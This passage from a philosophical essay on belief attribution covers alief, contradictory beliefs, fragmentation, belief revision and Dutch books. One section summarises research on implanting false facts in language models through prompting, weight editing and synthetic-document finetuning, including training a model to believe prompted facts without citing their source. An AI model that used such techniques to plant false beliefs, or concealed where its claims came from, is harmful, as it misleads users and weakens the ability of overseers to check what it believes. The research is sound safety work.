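He compares Juliet to a computer that runs well except after a print job. Its owner can call it stable when lending it to a child for games, but not when lending it to a friend who has a thesis to print. Similarly, if someone wants to know which side Juliet will take in a debate, we can say that she believes in equality, but a black student deciding whether to take her class needs a different answer.

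A missing disposition doesn't count against belief if something excuses it. A skater who believes that the ice is thin may fail to warn the others because the sun is in his eyes, or because he would enjoy seeing them fall in. Schwitzgebel calls these excusing conditions. He thinks the person trembling on a glass floor does believe that it will hold, since her reactions depart from that belief only in a narrow and arguably excusable way. Juliet's bias is much broader and affects the conclusions she draws about people. The distinction seems right, and his account has the advantage of allowing different verdicts on the two cases.

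One objection is that the account describes the split without explaining it. A reader of Schwitzgebel's blog post *two roles for belief attribution* (2017) suspected two separate states, finding it strange that someone could argue vehemently for a view and act clearly against it if only "one half-baked state" lay behind both. To predict how Juliet would grade anonymous essays, we need some idea of what triggers her bias, and a list of her past reactions is only a start. Schwitzgebel can reply that his account leaves the mechanism open. He also points out that theories based on internal representations need in-between cases too, because a representation may play only part of the role belief usually plays.

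Another problem for the account is Schwitzgebel's example of Ben, who reads that the bridge on his way to work will be closed for a month, then drives towards it the next two mornings. Schwitzgebel says Ben is in between believing and not believing that the bridge is closed, but agrees that Ben knows it is. He therefore has to accept that people can know something without fully believing it, which most philosophers deny. His reason is that knowledge is a capacity and belief a tendency, so Ben can have one without the other.

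Darrell Rowbottom thinks instead that Ben's degree of belief changes, from high when he reads the message to low when he is at the wheel. This view fits Ben's case better than Juliet's. Schwitzgebel objects that it can't describe Juliet's general attitude while she is mowing the lawn and thinking about neither race nor intelligence. She can also undervalue a black student's essay on equality while agreeing with its conclusion. Rowbottom defends his view against such criticisms in *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?* and proposes two mechanisms for the shifts.

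### A second kind of state

Gendler explains the visitor's fear by a state she calls alief. In an alief, association ties together a picture of the situation, a feeling and an impulse to act, and something in the surroundings or in the person's own mind sets it off. The visitor's alief is roughly that she is very high up, that this is dangerous and that she should get off. Gendler gives an everyday example too: people who set their watches five minutes fast hurry when they look at them, though they know the real time. Her argument goes like this:

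1. The visitor says that the floor is safe, would bet on it and reasons from it, so she believes it.
2. She still trembles and holds back.
3. She isn't deceiving others or herself, she isn't in doubt, and she hasn't forgotten that the floor is solid.
4. So something besides her beliefs about the floor makes her hold back.

The third premise needs the most support. People who deceive themselves are reluctant to state the belief they are hiding from, but the visitor readily says that the floor is solid. People in doubt feel relief when nothing goes wrong, but someone who shrinks back from a monster in a film doesn't leave the cinema feeling lucky that it stayed on the screen. If the visitor had forgotten that the floor was solid, she would do something much more drastic than hesitate.

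However, the conclusion doesn't yet require a new kind of state. In *Resisting Aliefs*, Kwong (2012) argues that ordinary beliefs and desires fully explain many of Gendler's cases. For instance, the visitor might believe that looking down will make her dizzy and want to avoid the dizziness, which would be reasonable however strong the floor is.

Alief is also a poor fit for Juliet. Her bias produces judgements, for example that an applicant isn't strong enough, which she then uses as reasons for a decision. Mere associations don't work as premises. If aliefs do, it is hard to see how they differ from beliefs.

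### Several things called belief

Perhaps the word "belief" covers more than one thing. Dennett distinguished belief, which shapes actions and reactions of all kinds, from opinion, which is mainly verbal. Keith Frankish drew a similar line between "basic belief" and "superbelief". The argument for such a division is this:

1. People use the word "belief" to predict both what someone will say after reflection and what she will do without reflection.
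2. Different states can be responsible for these, and in Juliet they conflict.
3. So the question of what Juliet believes is really two questions. In Dennett's terms, her opinion is that the races are equal and her belief is that they aren't.

But two labels aren't enough to describe Juliet's behaviour. She recoils from racist remarks without reflecting, and she can deliberate carefully about an applicant and still rank him too low. Schwitzgebel makes the same point with Ben, who might follow the car in front of him onto the detour if it turned off but drive on to the bridge if it didn't. Even his unreflective dispositions conflict with each other.

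Some philosophers think religious and political beliefs that resist evidence are a different kind of state from ordinary beliefs. Mandelbaum and Ballarini report a reply that these may be ordinary beliefs whose response to evidence is hidden by other motives, such as protecting one's self-image.

The five views agree on most of what Juliet and the visitor will do. They differ mainly over which part of that behaviour to call belief, and observing Juliet further may never settle that. Schwitzgebel accepts this and defends his choice on the practical ground that people who equate their beliefs with their sincere judgements will too easily think themselves free of prejudice. That reason has little force for machines, but an engineer can still follow his advice and report where a system acts on φ and where it doesn't, which is more useful than a bare yes or no.

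### Finding the cause of a disagreement

Most conflicts between the criteria have ordinary causes, and an observer should look for these before deciding that a case is like Juliet's.

| Pattern | Possible cause | Observation that would help identify it |
|---|---|---|
| A states φ but acts as if φ were false | Insincerity | A stops stating φ when it no longer gains by doing so |
| | Misunderstanding | A denies φ when the question uses another name for the same thing |
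| | Failure to retrieve φ | A bare reminder of φ just before the action changes what A does |
| | Undrawn conclusion | The reminder doesn't help, but spelling out what φ means for the action does |
| | Unusual goal | A acts on φ in a task with a different, known goal |
| A says yes to φ when asked but never raises it | The question made A work φ out | A doesn't act on φ until someone has asked |
| | Concealment, a form of insincerity | A acts on φ without being asked, and mentions it to people from whom it has nothing to hide |
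| A accepts premises that entail φ but won't accept φ | Undrawn conclusion | A accepts φ after more time or when shown the steps |
| | Misunderstanding | A accepts φ in other words |
| | Insincerity | A denies φ but uses it as a premise in its own plans |
| A denies φ but acts as if φ were true | Insincerity | A bets on φ when nobody will learn of the bet |
| | Unusual goal | A would do the same whether or not φ were true |
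| | Failure to retrieve "not φ" | A reminder that A has denied φ changes what A does |

Juliet's case is hard because none of these checks removes the conflict. She is sincere, understands the words, knows how equality applies to grading and wants to be fair. Reminders help her only for a while.

The delivery planner shows the first pattern. The company can save a copy of the program and start each check from the same state, which nobody can do with Ben. The planner is unlikely to be insincere, because nothing rewards it for pleasing the dispatcher.

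The dispatcher could first ask whether "crossing 14", the map's name for the bridge, is open. If the planner answers "open", it is in Pierre's position, treating one bridge as two because it has two names. If it answers "closed", she can then have it schedule the repair crew. If it picks Sunday because of the closure, she should check whether it has the delivery goal she assumes, since someone may have told it to inspect the barriers.

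Next she can enter "the bridge is closed today" just before the planner sets the delivery route. If the route changes, the planner had probably failed to retrieve the fact earlier. This inference depends on the planner having already answered "closed", because a reminder can also give a system information it never had. If the route stays the same, she can add that vans cannot cross a closed bridge. If the route changes then, that suggests the planner had the fact but hadn't connected it with the route.

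If nothing changes the route, the program's route-finder may not read the memory. Saying simply that the planner believes, or doesn't believe, that the bridge is closed would then be misleading. The dispatcher needs to know that the planner uses the closure to answer questions but not to plan deliveries.

### Implanting false facts in a language model

With a language model, researchers can put a belief in place themselves and then see which criteria detect it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did this with 24 false facts, mostly using the model Llama 3.3 70B. They sorted the facts by how believable they were:

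- Egregious facts contradict basic knowledge, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law.
- Subtle facts are technical falsehoods, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air.
- Some facts concern events before the model's training data ended, such as that the golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022.
- Others concern later events, about which the model had read nothing.

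For each false fact, the researchers wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true, and tried three ways of implanting it. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts and kept the best. For mechanistic editing, they used a method called AlphaEdit to change selected weights so that the model would, for example, link the baking temperature of a cake with 450°F instead of 350°F. For synthetic document finetuning, a language model wrote 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other documents that agreed with the fact. The researchers then trained Llama further on these, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

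The researchers tested whether the model used the fact in other tasks. For the cake example, they asked it to write code for a smart oven (a practical task), describe temperature safety rules for a commercial bakery (a direct consequence), and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, since hotter ovens presumably wear out sooner (a consequence several steps away). The oven code comes closest to the action criterion, and the other two tasks come closest to the entailment criterion.

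To test assent, they asked the model open questions about the fact and then challenged its answers. They told the model that it had learned something false and should answer from common sense, asked it to find the error in a text that agreed with the fact, and had Claude argue against the fact for four turns.

Finally, they used probes to test whether the model represented the false fact internally the way it represents truths. They trained a standard probe to distinguish ordinary true statements from false ones. They trained an adversarial probe on implanted facts as well, both true and false, and tested whether it could detect a false one on a topic outside its training data.

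| Method | Used in other work | Survived challenge | Looked true to the standard probe | Passed the adversarial probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Mostly yes | No | Mostly yes | Mostly no |
| Mechanistic editing | No | No | Mostly no | Mostly no |
| Synthetic documents | Mostly yes | Yes, except for some egregious facts | Yes, except for the most egregious facts | Only for the most believable facts |

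An observer who looked only at the practical tasks would have concluded that the prompted model held beliefs that it dropped when challenged. In one example, the false claim was that Kansas voters had approved a 2022 amendment removing abortion protections, when they had rejected it. When told that it had learned something false, the prompted model gave the true result. The model trained on documents maintained the false claim and defended it in debate with invented details about turnout.

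### Belief, pretence and salience

A model trained on such documents might only be pretending to believe them, so Slocum and colleagues compared it with an ordinary model told to pretend that the fact was true. The pretending model did well on simple questions but much worse when asked to scrutinise its own reasoning. In scenarios where a false answer would do harm, it gave up the subtle facts and the false past events far more often than the trained model did. Because the risk of harm gives a pretender a reason to stop, this difference is good evidence that the trained model was not pretending.

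Unprompted assertion was a poor guide to belief. Without the web pages and a further precaution in training, models sometimes brought up the implanted fact where it was irrelevant. One model that had learned a false story about a drug for the nerve disease ALS mentioned the drug when asked about careers in health policy. When the researchers asked such models to name something false they had recently learned, the models named the implanted fact about as often as when asked for something true. The training had made the subject come up easily, and an observer could mistake this for conviction.

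The egregious facts produced a split like Juliet's. A model trained to accept the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Schwitzgebel's advice works well here, because the useful report describes both behaviours.

Someone can believe a claim and still give it up when challenged. A cook who changes her mind about baking cakes at 450°F after reading a good cookbook did believe it before. The trained models often gave up the implanted fact when a simulated web search returned the true account. But the original model accepted false accounts from the same kind of search, so this test mostly measured how far models defer to what they have just read. Passing the tests of consequences also doesn't prove that a model worked out the consequences itself, because the training documents may have described them.

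The adversarial probe has a similar limit. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have detected traces of this difference. It could then distinguish implanted facts from ordinary ones even if the model fully believed both.

### Believing whatever the prompt contains

Document training requires a separate training run for each set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train one model that would believe any fact placed in a marked part of its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, on documents about many false facts, putting the relevant fact in the prompt before each document. Then they gave it false facts that it hadn't seen in training. One was that New York City was the capital of Canada and lay in the Himalayas, and a user then asked for help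 planning a trip to Canada's capital.

A response counted as showing belief only if it followed a fact given in the prompt without citing the prompt as its source. On simple questions, 9% of the original model's responses met this standard. The figure rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and to 86% after training on 10,000. The original model often went along with a false fact too, but it almost always cited the prompt as its source.

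The beliefs implanted by the new method were weaker than those from separate document training when a user asked whether the model was sure and then insisted that reliable references supported the opposite. But separate training damaged the models' ability to tell real things from invented ones, an ability the new method mostly preserved. Some of the apparent depth of implanted beliefs may therefore come from the model becoming less careful about what is real.

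Sutradhar and Roger also rewarded the model for following the fact without mentioning its source. This raised its scores on several tests, including the one with an insistent user, but Sutradhar and Roger warn that it may have taught the model not to mention the prompt without making it believe the fact more firmly. They therefore checked the model's activations for signs of words such as "false" and "wrong" while it answered. When the prompt contained a false fact, these signs were strong in the original model but about as weak in the trained models as they were for true facts.

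That is evidence of belief rather than mere compliance, at least for facts about the outside world. Sutradhar and Roger don't claim the same for facts about the model's own situation, such as whether someone is testing it. For those facts, they measured only whether the model's behaviour changed, and in their first experiments the special marking did not work clearly better than putting the same text in an ordinary system prompt.

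## Beliefs that contradict one another

Slocum and colleagues trained a model to accept an inverse cube law of gravity. The model relied on the law in some tasks and called it false in others. An observer who takes each as a sign of belief must conclude that the model believes both the law and its denial. In ordinary logic, a contradiction implies every statement, so an observer who also assumes that the model believes whatever its beliefs imply must conclude that it believes everything.

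### Why a contradiction entails everything

Suppose the delivery planner believes that the bridge is open and also that it is not open. Three lines are enough to derive that the moon is made of cheese:

1. The bridge is open.
2. So the bridge is open or the moon is made of cheese.
3. But the bridge is not open, so the moon is made of cheese.

Line 2 holds because an "or" sentence is true whenever one of its parts is true. Line 3 rules out the first part, which leaves the second. The same steps would prove any other sentence in place of the one about the moon, including its denial, a result logicians call explosion.

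If a system believes a contradiction and everything that follows from its beliefs, then it believes every sentence. An observer can't use such beliefs to predict behaviour, because they imply both that a planner will take a bridge and that it won't. The observer must therefore either never ascribe contradictory beliefs or limit what follows from them.

### How the criterion affects the verdict

Contradictory beliefs are easiest to find by the assent criterion, since a speaker can say yes to a sentence and later to its denial. In Hintikka's possible-worlds account, no world makes both φ and "not φ" true, so if a person believed both, no world would be compatible with their beliefs and they would count as believing everything. Logicians usually prevent this by requiring that at least one world be compatible with a person's beliefs, which makes it impossible to believe a contradiction.

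Under the explanation criterion, an observer should ascribe contradictory beliefs only as a last resort. McCarthy wanted the ascribed beliefs to be as consistent as possible, so the observer should first check whether the speaker was lying or has changed her mind. Sometimes neither explanation works. At a conference, Gendler once borrowed money from a friend because she had forgotten her wallet, then looked for the wallet to put the money in. Johnston (2022), in *Contradictions and the structure of reasoning*, accepts this as a case of inconsistent beliefs caused by a moment's forgetfulness.

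The philosopher Donald Davidson held that a person can have contradictory beliefs only if a boundary in the mind separates them, and that nobody can be aware of both sides of a contradiction they believe. In his example, Carlos has failed his driving test twice. He believes, with good reason, that he will fail again, but the thought is so painful that he also comes to believe he will pass.

By the action criterion, the planner can hold contradictory beliefs across several actions, but not within one. It can't choose a route that relies on the bridge being both open and closed, but it can rely on the bridge being open when it plans deliveries and closed when it schedules the repair crew. Perlis thought that people usually keep direct contradictions out of any one plan. For example, Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican, and Quakers are typically pacifists, while Republicans typically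 aren't. Someone planning to approach Nixon might consider both the possibility that he was a pacifist and the possibility that he wasn't, but wouldn't make a plan that assumed both.

### The preface and the lottery

Careful thinkers also end up with contradictory beliefs. In the preface paradox, which David Makinson published in 1965, an author has checked every claim in her book and believes each one. She also writes in the preface that the book surely contains mistakes, because all her earlier books did. Her beliefs can't all be true, yet each seems reasonable. If the book makes 300 independent claims and she is 99% sure of each, the probability that all of them are true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

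Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox, from 1961, has the same structure. A fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and one winner. If a 99.9% probability is enough for belief, we should believe of each ticket that it will lose. We also believe that one ticket will win. These 1,001 beliefs can't all be true, although any 1,000 of them could be.

Gendler could correct her mistake as soon as she noticed it, but the author can't, because she has no more reason to withdraw one claim in the book than another, and withdrawing the preface would be arrogant.

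### Israel's argument and the gap in it

In 1980 David Israel, a researcher in artificial intelligence, argued that any sensible reasoner will have some false beliefs and good reason to think so. It will therefore believe that "at least one of my beliefs is false", which Perlis called Israel's Sentence. Israel suggested that this makes its beliefs inconsistent, since it takes each of them to be true and also takes at least one to be false.

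Perlis found a gap in this argument. Suppose a reasoner has just three beliefs: α, β and Israel's Sentence. To derive a contradiction, it would have to infer that the three are not all true. But Israel's Sentence refers only to "my beliefs", so the reasoner also needs to know that it has no other beliefs. That would be a fourth belief, and few reasoners know everything they believe.

The three beliefs are consistent, because they could all be true if the reasoner also had a fourth belief that was false. An outsider who knows that the reasoner has only three beliefs can tell that at least one of them is false, but the reasoner can't derive this from what it believes.

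Perlis added that the opposite attitude is often worse. A reasoner that believes all its beliefs are true, and is allowed to conclude that it believes whatever it has inferred, often ends up with a real inconsistency.

### Perlis's two theorems

Perlis repaired the argument using default reasoning, which means drawing a conclusion because nothing known counts against it. Most people who are told that Tweety is a bird conclude that Tweety can fly. If they learn that Tweety is an ostrich, they withdraw that conclusion. Perlis called the step from "Tweety can presumably fly" to "Tweety can fly" a "jump", and the later correction a "fix".

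A reasoner that jumps to conclusions knows that some of them are wrong. If it keeps a list of the conclusions it has jumped to, it can doubt that everything on the list is true without having to list all its other beliefs. Perlis called a reasoner quandaried if it believes that the members of some finite, explicitly listed set of its own beliefs are not all true.

**Theorem 1.** No quandaried reasoner is consistent.

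*Proof.* Let the listed beliefs be B₁ to Bₙ. The reasoner believes each of them and also believes "not (B₁ and … and Bₙ)". No possible situation makes all of these beliefs true.

The second theorem gives conditions under which a reasoner ends up quandaried. It uses two more definitions:

- A reasoner is recollective if it has a complete list of the conclusions it has drawn by default, and knows for each whether it still believes it.
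- A reasoner is Socratic if it believes that at least one default conclusion it still believes is false, and also believes, for every sentence, that if the sentence is false then its denial holds.

**Theorem 2.** No reasoner that is both recollective and Socratic is consistent.

*Proof.*

1. Being Socratic, the reasoner believes that some default conclusion it still believes is false.
2. Being recollective, it has the full list of its default conclusions, so one item on the list must be both false and still believed.
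3. It knows which items it has given up, and can cross them off. One of the remaining items must be false.
4. It believes each remaining item, and it believes that they are not all true. It is therefore quandaried, and by Theorem 1 it is inconsistent.

If the reasoner has given up every item, nothing is left after step 3 and the contradiction is immediate.

A designer would want both properties. A program needs a record of its defaults to explain an earlier output that Tweety could fly, and it shouldn't treat those defaults as certain, because defaults can have exceptions. The delivery planner would acquire both properties if it logged every road it had assumed to be open and learned from experience that, at any given time, a few of these assumptions are wrong.

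### The zookeeper

Perlis illustrated the theorem with a zookeeper who has 1,000 birds, each of a kind that normally flies. His written records list every bird as healthy and so able to fly. He won't leave any cage door open, and he won't pick out any bird for the vet to examine. But he worries when the vet is late, because he believes that some of the birds are ill and can't fly.

By Perlis's definition of use-belief, the zookeeper believes of each of the 1,000 birds that it can fly, and also believes that at least one of them can't. Together his beliefs entail a contradiction, but no two of them contradict each other directly. Perlis called such a person quasi-consistent. The zookeeper could defend each entry in his record and still refuse to say that all the birds can fly. He may have noticed that his beliefs imply this and rejected it as impossible, so his refusal need not be a failure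 of logic.

A detective with ten suspects in a murder case might sensibly treat each of them as possibly dangerous, but if she did the same with 1,000 suspects, she would never get anything done.

Programs that must keep their beliefs consistent avoid the zookeeper's position only by giving up conclusions he needs. Perlis examined circumscription, McCarthy's method of assuming as few exceptions as possible. Given only that Tweety is a bird, a program using this method concludes that Tweety flies. If we add that some bird doesn't fly, the program can no longer conclude anything about whether Tweety flies, because Tweety might be that bird. It does conclude that exactly one bird can't fly, though the evidence doesn't support such a precise number.

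### Are default conclusions really beliefs?

The computer scientist J. Terry Nutter objected to drawing unqualified conclusions from rules that have exceptions. On this view, the zookeeper should conclude only that each bird can presumably fly. A thousand such conclusions are consistent with "some bird can't fly", so there is no contradiction.

Perlis replied that people plan with the unqualified sentence, whatever they would say about it on reflection. Someone who wants a cup to fall lets go of it. If somebody points out that there is honey on the cup and it may stick to her fingers, she changes her plan. The new information conflicts with "the cup will fall when I let go". It doesn't conflict with "the cup will fall unless something like honey prevents it", but that weaker sentence wouldn't explain why she had simply let go. Perlis granted that calling a belief "tentative" can hide the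 inconsistency, but he thought it would reappear whenever the reasoner acted.

Chan (1992), in *The Zoo Keeper's Paradox*, argued, much as Nutter did, that a rational agent needs to believe only that some of its beliefs are possibly or probably false, which is consistent with all of them. Chan then argued that the zookeeper's behaviour doesn't show contradictory beliefs either, because it depends on his values as well as his beliefs.

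In Chan's version there are ten eagles, and a laboratory reports that some are infected but has mixed up the blood samples. Let p be the probability that a given eagle is sick and can't fly. Keeping the eagle in the zoo is worth 1 and losing it is worth 0. If a closed door does a sick eagle no harm, then

(expected value of closing the door) − (expected value of opening it) = 1 − p.

This is positive unless p is exactly 1. The zookeeper should close the door even if he is 90% sure that the eagle is sick, so the closed door is no evidence that he believes it can fly.

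Chan also considered a case in which a sick eagle will die behind a closed door but stay and recover if the door is open. If a healthy eagle is worth u, the difference becomes (1 − p) − pu. With p at 10% and u at 5, this is 0.4, so he should close the door. With u at 20, as it might be for an endangered species, it is −1.1, so he should open the door even though he thinks the eagle is 90% likely to be healthy. Someone who saw only his actions would conclude that he believes it is sick.

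Chan is right about the doors, and a person who has only degrees of belief can be 99.9% sure that each bird can fly and certain that one is too ill to fly, without contradiction. But the reply is less convincing for a program that writes "bird 17 can fly" in its records, with no probability attached, and later plans from that line. Its records contradict what it believes about its own error rate. For people, the dispute depends on whether they ever simply believe something or always keep track of the odds, and it seems unlikely that anyone keeps track of the odds for 1,000 birds.

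### Giving up closure

If we should expect people to hold contradictory beliefs, an observer needs a way to ascribe those beliefs without also ascribing every other belief, since in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction. The simplest way is to deny that people believe everything that follows from their beliefs. For example, the zookeeper believes each of 1,000 sentences but not the single sentence that joins them with "and".

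An outright ban on combining beliefs would be too strict, since the planner could never conclude from "the bridge is closed on Sundays" and "today is Sunday" that the bridge is closed today. A better rule uses probability. The chance that several premises are all true is at least 1 minus the sum of their separate chances of being false. If a reasoner is 99% sure of each of two premises, she can be at least 98% sure of both. With 1,000 premises at 99.9% each, the guaranteed minimum is 1 − 1,000 × 0.001 = 0. A reasoner can therefore safely draw conclusions from a few firm beliefs, but not conclusions that depend on the zookeeper's whole record.

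Limiting closure in this way means that an observer can no longer infer a system's beliefs from its premises alone. She also has to know how many premises an argument uses and how firmly the system holds each one. The limit doesn't help with direct contradictions either, because explosion requires only two premises.

### Keeping the beliefs apart

Fragmentation deals with direct contradictions by placing the two beliefs in separate bodies of belief. Each body is consistent and closed under entailment, and each guides the person in different circumstances. David Lewis proposed this in 1982, and Stalnaker used it to explain failures of logical omniscience. Johnston takes an example from Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo, who adapted it from Lewis. On foot, Andy thinks Charing Cross Road runs east–west, but on the train a misleading bend in the line makes him think it runs north–south. He never acts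 on both beliefs at once, so he never has together the two premises that explosion requires.

Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, argue that to account for a person's behaviour we have to say both what information she has and under what conditions she can access it. In their example, reported by Johnston, Jack remembers that Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 2H when asked who she is, but can't answer when asked who lives in apartment 2H. Similarly, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother but, given her name, couldn't identify her son.

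In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Elga and Rayo (2021) turn this into a theory of decision. They represent one mind with several sets of degrees of belief, each tied to a kind of choice, and the person maximises expected utility using whichever set applies. The delivery planner might be 99% sure that the bridge is closed when it answers the dispatcher and 1% sure when it plans a route. As a thinker's attention shifts, further obvious logical consequences become available to her.

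The theory needs an independent way to tell where one fragment ends and another begins, because otherwise an observer could explain any inconsistency by adding a fragment. For language models, one natural boundary is the conversation. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* lists three things that might have the beliefs: the underlying model, a single conversation with it, and the model while it is playing a particular character. If each conversation is a separate believer, a model that calls the Earth round in one and flat in another is showing a disagreement between two believers rather than a contradiction within one.

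Fragmentation fits Andy's case, because he hasn't noticed his mistake and would correct it if he did. It fits the preface case much less well, because the author is considering her claims and her doubts together. Johnston argues that it is sometimes rational to reason with two conflicting bodies of belief at once. One of Johnston's cases, from the philosopher Berislav Marušić, is a smoker who resolves to quit for the fourth time. Her record suggests that she will fail, but she also has to regard success as up to her. Ignoring her record may leave her too confident to take precautions, while thinking only about it may make her lose the sense that she can decide.

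### Logics in which contradictions do not spread

Another approach keeps all the beliefs together and changes the logic. Logicians call a logic paraconsistent if contradictions don't entail everything in it. Nuel Belnap designed the best-known one for computers in 1977. He imagined a machine that takes information from several people, each usually reliable, who sometimes disagree. For each sentence, the machine records one of four values:

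- True: someone has told it that the sentence is true, and nobody that it is false.
- False: someone has told it that the sentence is false, and nobody that it is true.
- Both: it has heard that the sentence is true and also that it is false.
- Neither: it has heard nothing either way.

Levesque's situations, which he used to limit closure, assign sentences the same four values. To see how these values block explosion, suppose that one driver tells the machine the bridge is open, another tells it the bridge is not open, and nobody has said what the moon is made of. "The bridge is open" then has the value Both, because the machine has been told both it and its denial. "The bridge is open or the moon is made of cheese" counts as true because its first part does, but "the moon is made of cheese" still has the value Neither. The derivation fails at line 3, because being told that the bridge is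 not open no longer rules out that it is open.

The drawback is that people constantly rely on the inference in line 3. Someone told that the bridge or the tunnel is open, and that the bridge is not open, would head for the tunnel. Belnap's machine can't draw that conclusion by logic alone, even when no reports conflict. A program could restore the inference for sentences without conflicting reports, but it would then have to withdraw conclusions whenever a new report created a conflict.

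It is also unclear what the value Both describes in a believer's mind. Schwarz raises a related doubt about explaining mistakes by impossible situations. He once overlooked that his chess move allowed an easy checkmate. On this explanation, he gave some probability to an impossible situation in which the move was safe. He can't say what that situation would be like, and finds fragmentation more promising. Belnap's values make better sense as a record of what a machine has been told than as a description of what it expects.

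### Noticing a contradiction and repairing it

None of these approaches describes what people usually do about a contradiction, which is to notice it after a while and do something about it. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis (1990), in *Reasoning Situated in Time I*, built a logic that does this. In their step logic, reasoning takes place in numbered steps, and at each step the reasoner draws only the conclusions that its rules allow from the step before. It never has more than finitely many beliefs, so a contradiction can't produce every sentence at once. Three of the rules do most of the work:

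- If a sentence comes up at one step but the reasoner doesn't believe it then, at the next step it notes that it didn't know it.
- If a step contains both a sentence and its denial, the next step contains a note of the contradiction.
- Beliefs carry over from one step to the next, except for the two sides of a contradiction that the reasoner has just noted.

Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis tested this on a problem from Robert Moore. When asked whether they have a brother, most people reason that they would know if they had one. Someone might reason this way while also working out from her other beliefs that she does have a brother.

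| Step | What is new |
|---|---|
| 1 | "My parents have two sons." "If they have two sons, I have a brother." "If I didn't know a moment ago that I have a brother, I don't have one." |
| 2 | "I have a brother." "At step 1, I didn't know that I have a brother." |
| 3 | "I don't have a brother." |
| 4 | "Step 3 contained a contradiction about whether I have a brother." |
| 5 | Both sides drop out, but "I have a brother" comes back, because it follows again from the first two sentences. |

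The denial doesn't come back. She knew by step 3 that she had a brother, so the third sentence no longer supports the denial. From step 5 on, her beliefs are consistent. The planner could use the same rules if it assumed that it would know about any closure while still working out that today is Sunday.

This repair worked because one of the two contradictory beliefs depended on the reasoner not knowing something it had since learned. If both beliefs follow from other lasting beliefs, both return. The reasoner then has to trace the contradiction to its source, which these rules don't let it do. A small change to the third sentence also made the false conclusion return at every later step. Because the reasoner notices only direct contradictions, it could, like the zookeeper, hold 1,001 inconsistent beliefs indefinitely and find nothing to repair.

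Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis didn't think that every contradiction deserves attention. If Dudley has to save Nell from an oncoming train and finds that two of his beliefs conflict, he may do best to deal with the conflict later. They conjectured that there is a powerful class of step logics that always recover after finitely many contradictory inputs, but they didn't prove it. Perlis and others later developed step logic into active logic, which keeps the moving present and the handling of contradictions. An observer can no longer give a single answer to what the system believes, because the answer depends on the step and on the order in which the system reasoned.

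### Belief revision

The theory of belief revision describes which beliefs a system should hold after it resolves a contradiction. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson gave the theory its standard form in 1985. When a system that believes "not φ" learns φ, it should first give up only enough to stop believing "not φ". It should then add φ and everything that follows from φ and its remaining beliefs.

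Suppose a driver radios the planner that the bridge is open today. The planner has to drop "the bridge is closed today", but that sentence follows from "the bridge is closed on Sundays" and "today is Sunday", so it has to drop one of those as well. Logic doesn't determine which. The theory assumes that the planner holds some beliefs more firmly than others and drops the less firm one. If it trusts its calendar more than its rule about the bridge, it drops the rule.

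An observer has to infer this ranking from what the system gives up. The theory also assumes that a system believes everything that follows from its beliefs. Any inconsistent system would then believe every sentence, so the theory treats all such systems as alike. It can explain how a system avoids a contradiction, but it doesn't help explain one that knowingly lives with a contradiction, as the author and the zookeeper do. Later versions revise a list of sentences instead of everything that follows from it, so they can at least distinguish one inconsistent system from another.

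### Carol's bets

Degrees of belief can also conflict. Parikh imagines Carol, who gives X and Y each a probability of 0.3, but gives "X or Y" a probability of 0.8. These conflict because the probability of "X or Y" can't be more than the sum of the other two, which is 0.6.

Someone who knows Carol's probabilities can offer her a set of bets that is certain to lose her money. She thinks X and Y are each 30% likely, so she should be willing to sell two tickets for $3 each, one that pays $10 if X happens and one that pays $10 if Y happens. She thinks "X or Y" is 80% likely, so she should be willing to pay $8 for a ticket that pays $10 if at least one of them happens. She takes in $6 and spends $8, so she is down $2 before any ticket pays out.

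| What happens | Carol pays on the tickets she sold | Carol collects on the ticket she bought | Her overall result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither X nor Y | $0 | $0 | −$2 |
| Only one of them | $10 | $10 | −$2 |
| Both | $20 | $10 | −$12 |

A set of bets like this is called a Dutch book. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that degrees of belief fit the rules of probability if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against whoever holds them. Degrees of belief that allow a Dutch book are called incoherent. Parikh used the same word for a different fault, denying what follows from one's beliefs.

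Parikh argued that Carol's probabilities are unwise but possible, since nothing prevents her from accepting the bets. An observer who identifies her beliefs by the bets she takes can ascribe incoherent beliefs to her without paradox. Yamin and colleagues similarly allow that a decision maker can truthfully hold beliefs that don't form a valid probability distribution.

Carol might refuse the third bet once she sees the trap. The example shows that she puts different values on things that must be worth the same, not that she will lose money. The conflict is also limited. It could cost her $2 on $30 worth of tickets, and a smaller conflict would cost her less. An observer can therefore ask how incoherent a system is, which makes much more sense for most people and machines than asking whether they are perfectly coherent.

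### Incoherent probabilities in language models

Researchers have begun to ask this about language models. Some of them study how a model changes its probabilities when it receives evidence. The standard rule is Bayes' theorem, which in terms of odds is

(new odds of H) = (old odds of H) × (probability of the evidence if H is true) / (probability of the evidence if H is false).

Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, measured how far models depart from Bayes' rule, an amount they call the information processing gap. They tried several ways of having a model take evidence into account. With some, the model updated its beliefs almost as Bayes' rule requires, while with others it seemed to follow a rule of thumb it had learned. The rules of thumb often led to better results on the final task than exact Bayesian calculation did.

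This can happen when a model's own probabilities are wrong. Suppose the planner gives odds of 1 to 9 that the bridge is closed, and believes that a traffic jam on the long road is nine times as likely when it is. If the planner sees a jam, it should move to 50% by Bayes' theorem. But if jams are really only three times as likely when the bridge is closed, the correct probability is 25%. A planner that moved only to 30% would violate Bayes' theorem by its own figures but be much closer to the truth. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' beliefs about the world are wrong in this way. So a departure from Bayes' theorem shows that a model's probabilities are inconsistent, but the error may lie in the probabilities it started with rather than in its final answer.

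Language models seem to become more consistent as they become more capable. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* tested five families of models trained only to predict text, and found that the larger and more capable models updated their probabilities more closely in line with the theorem.

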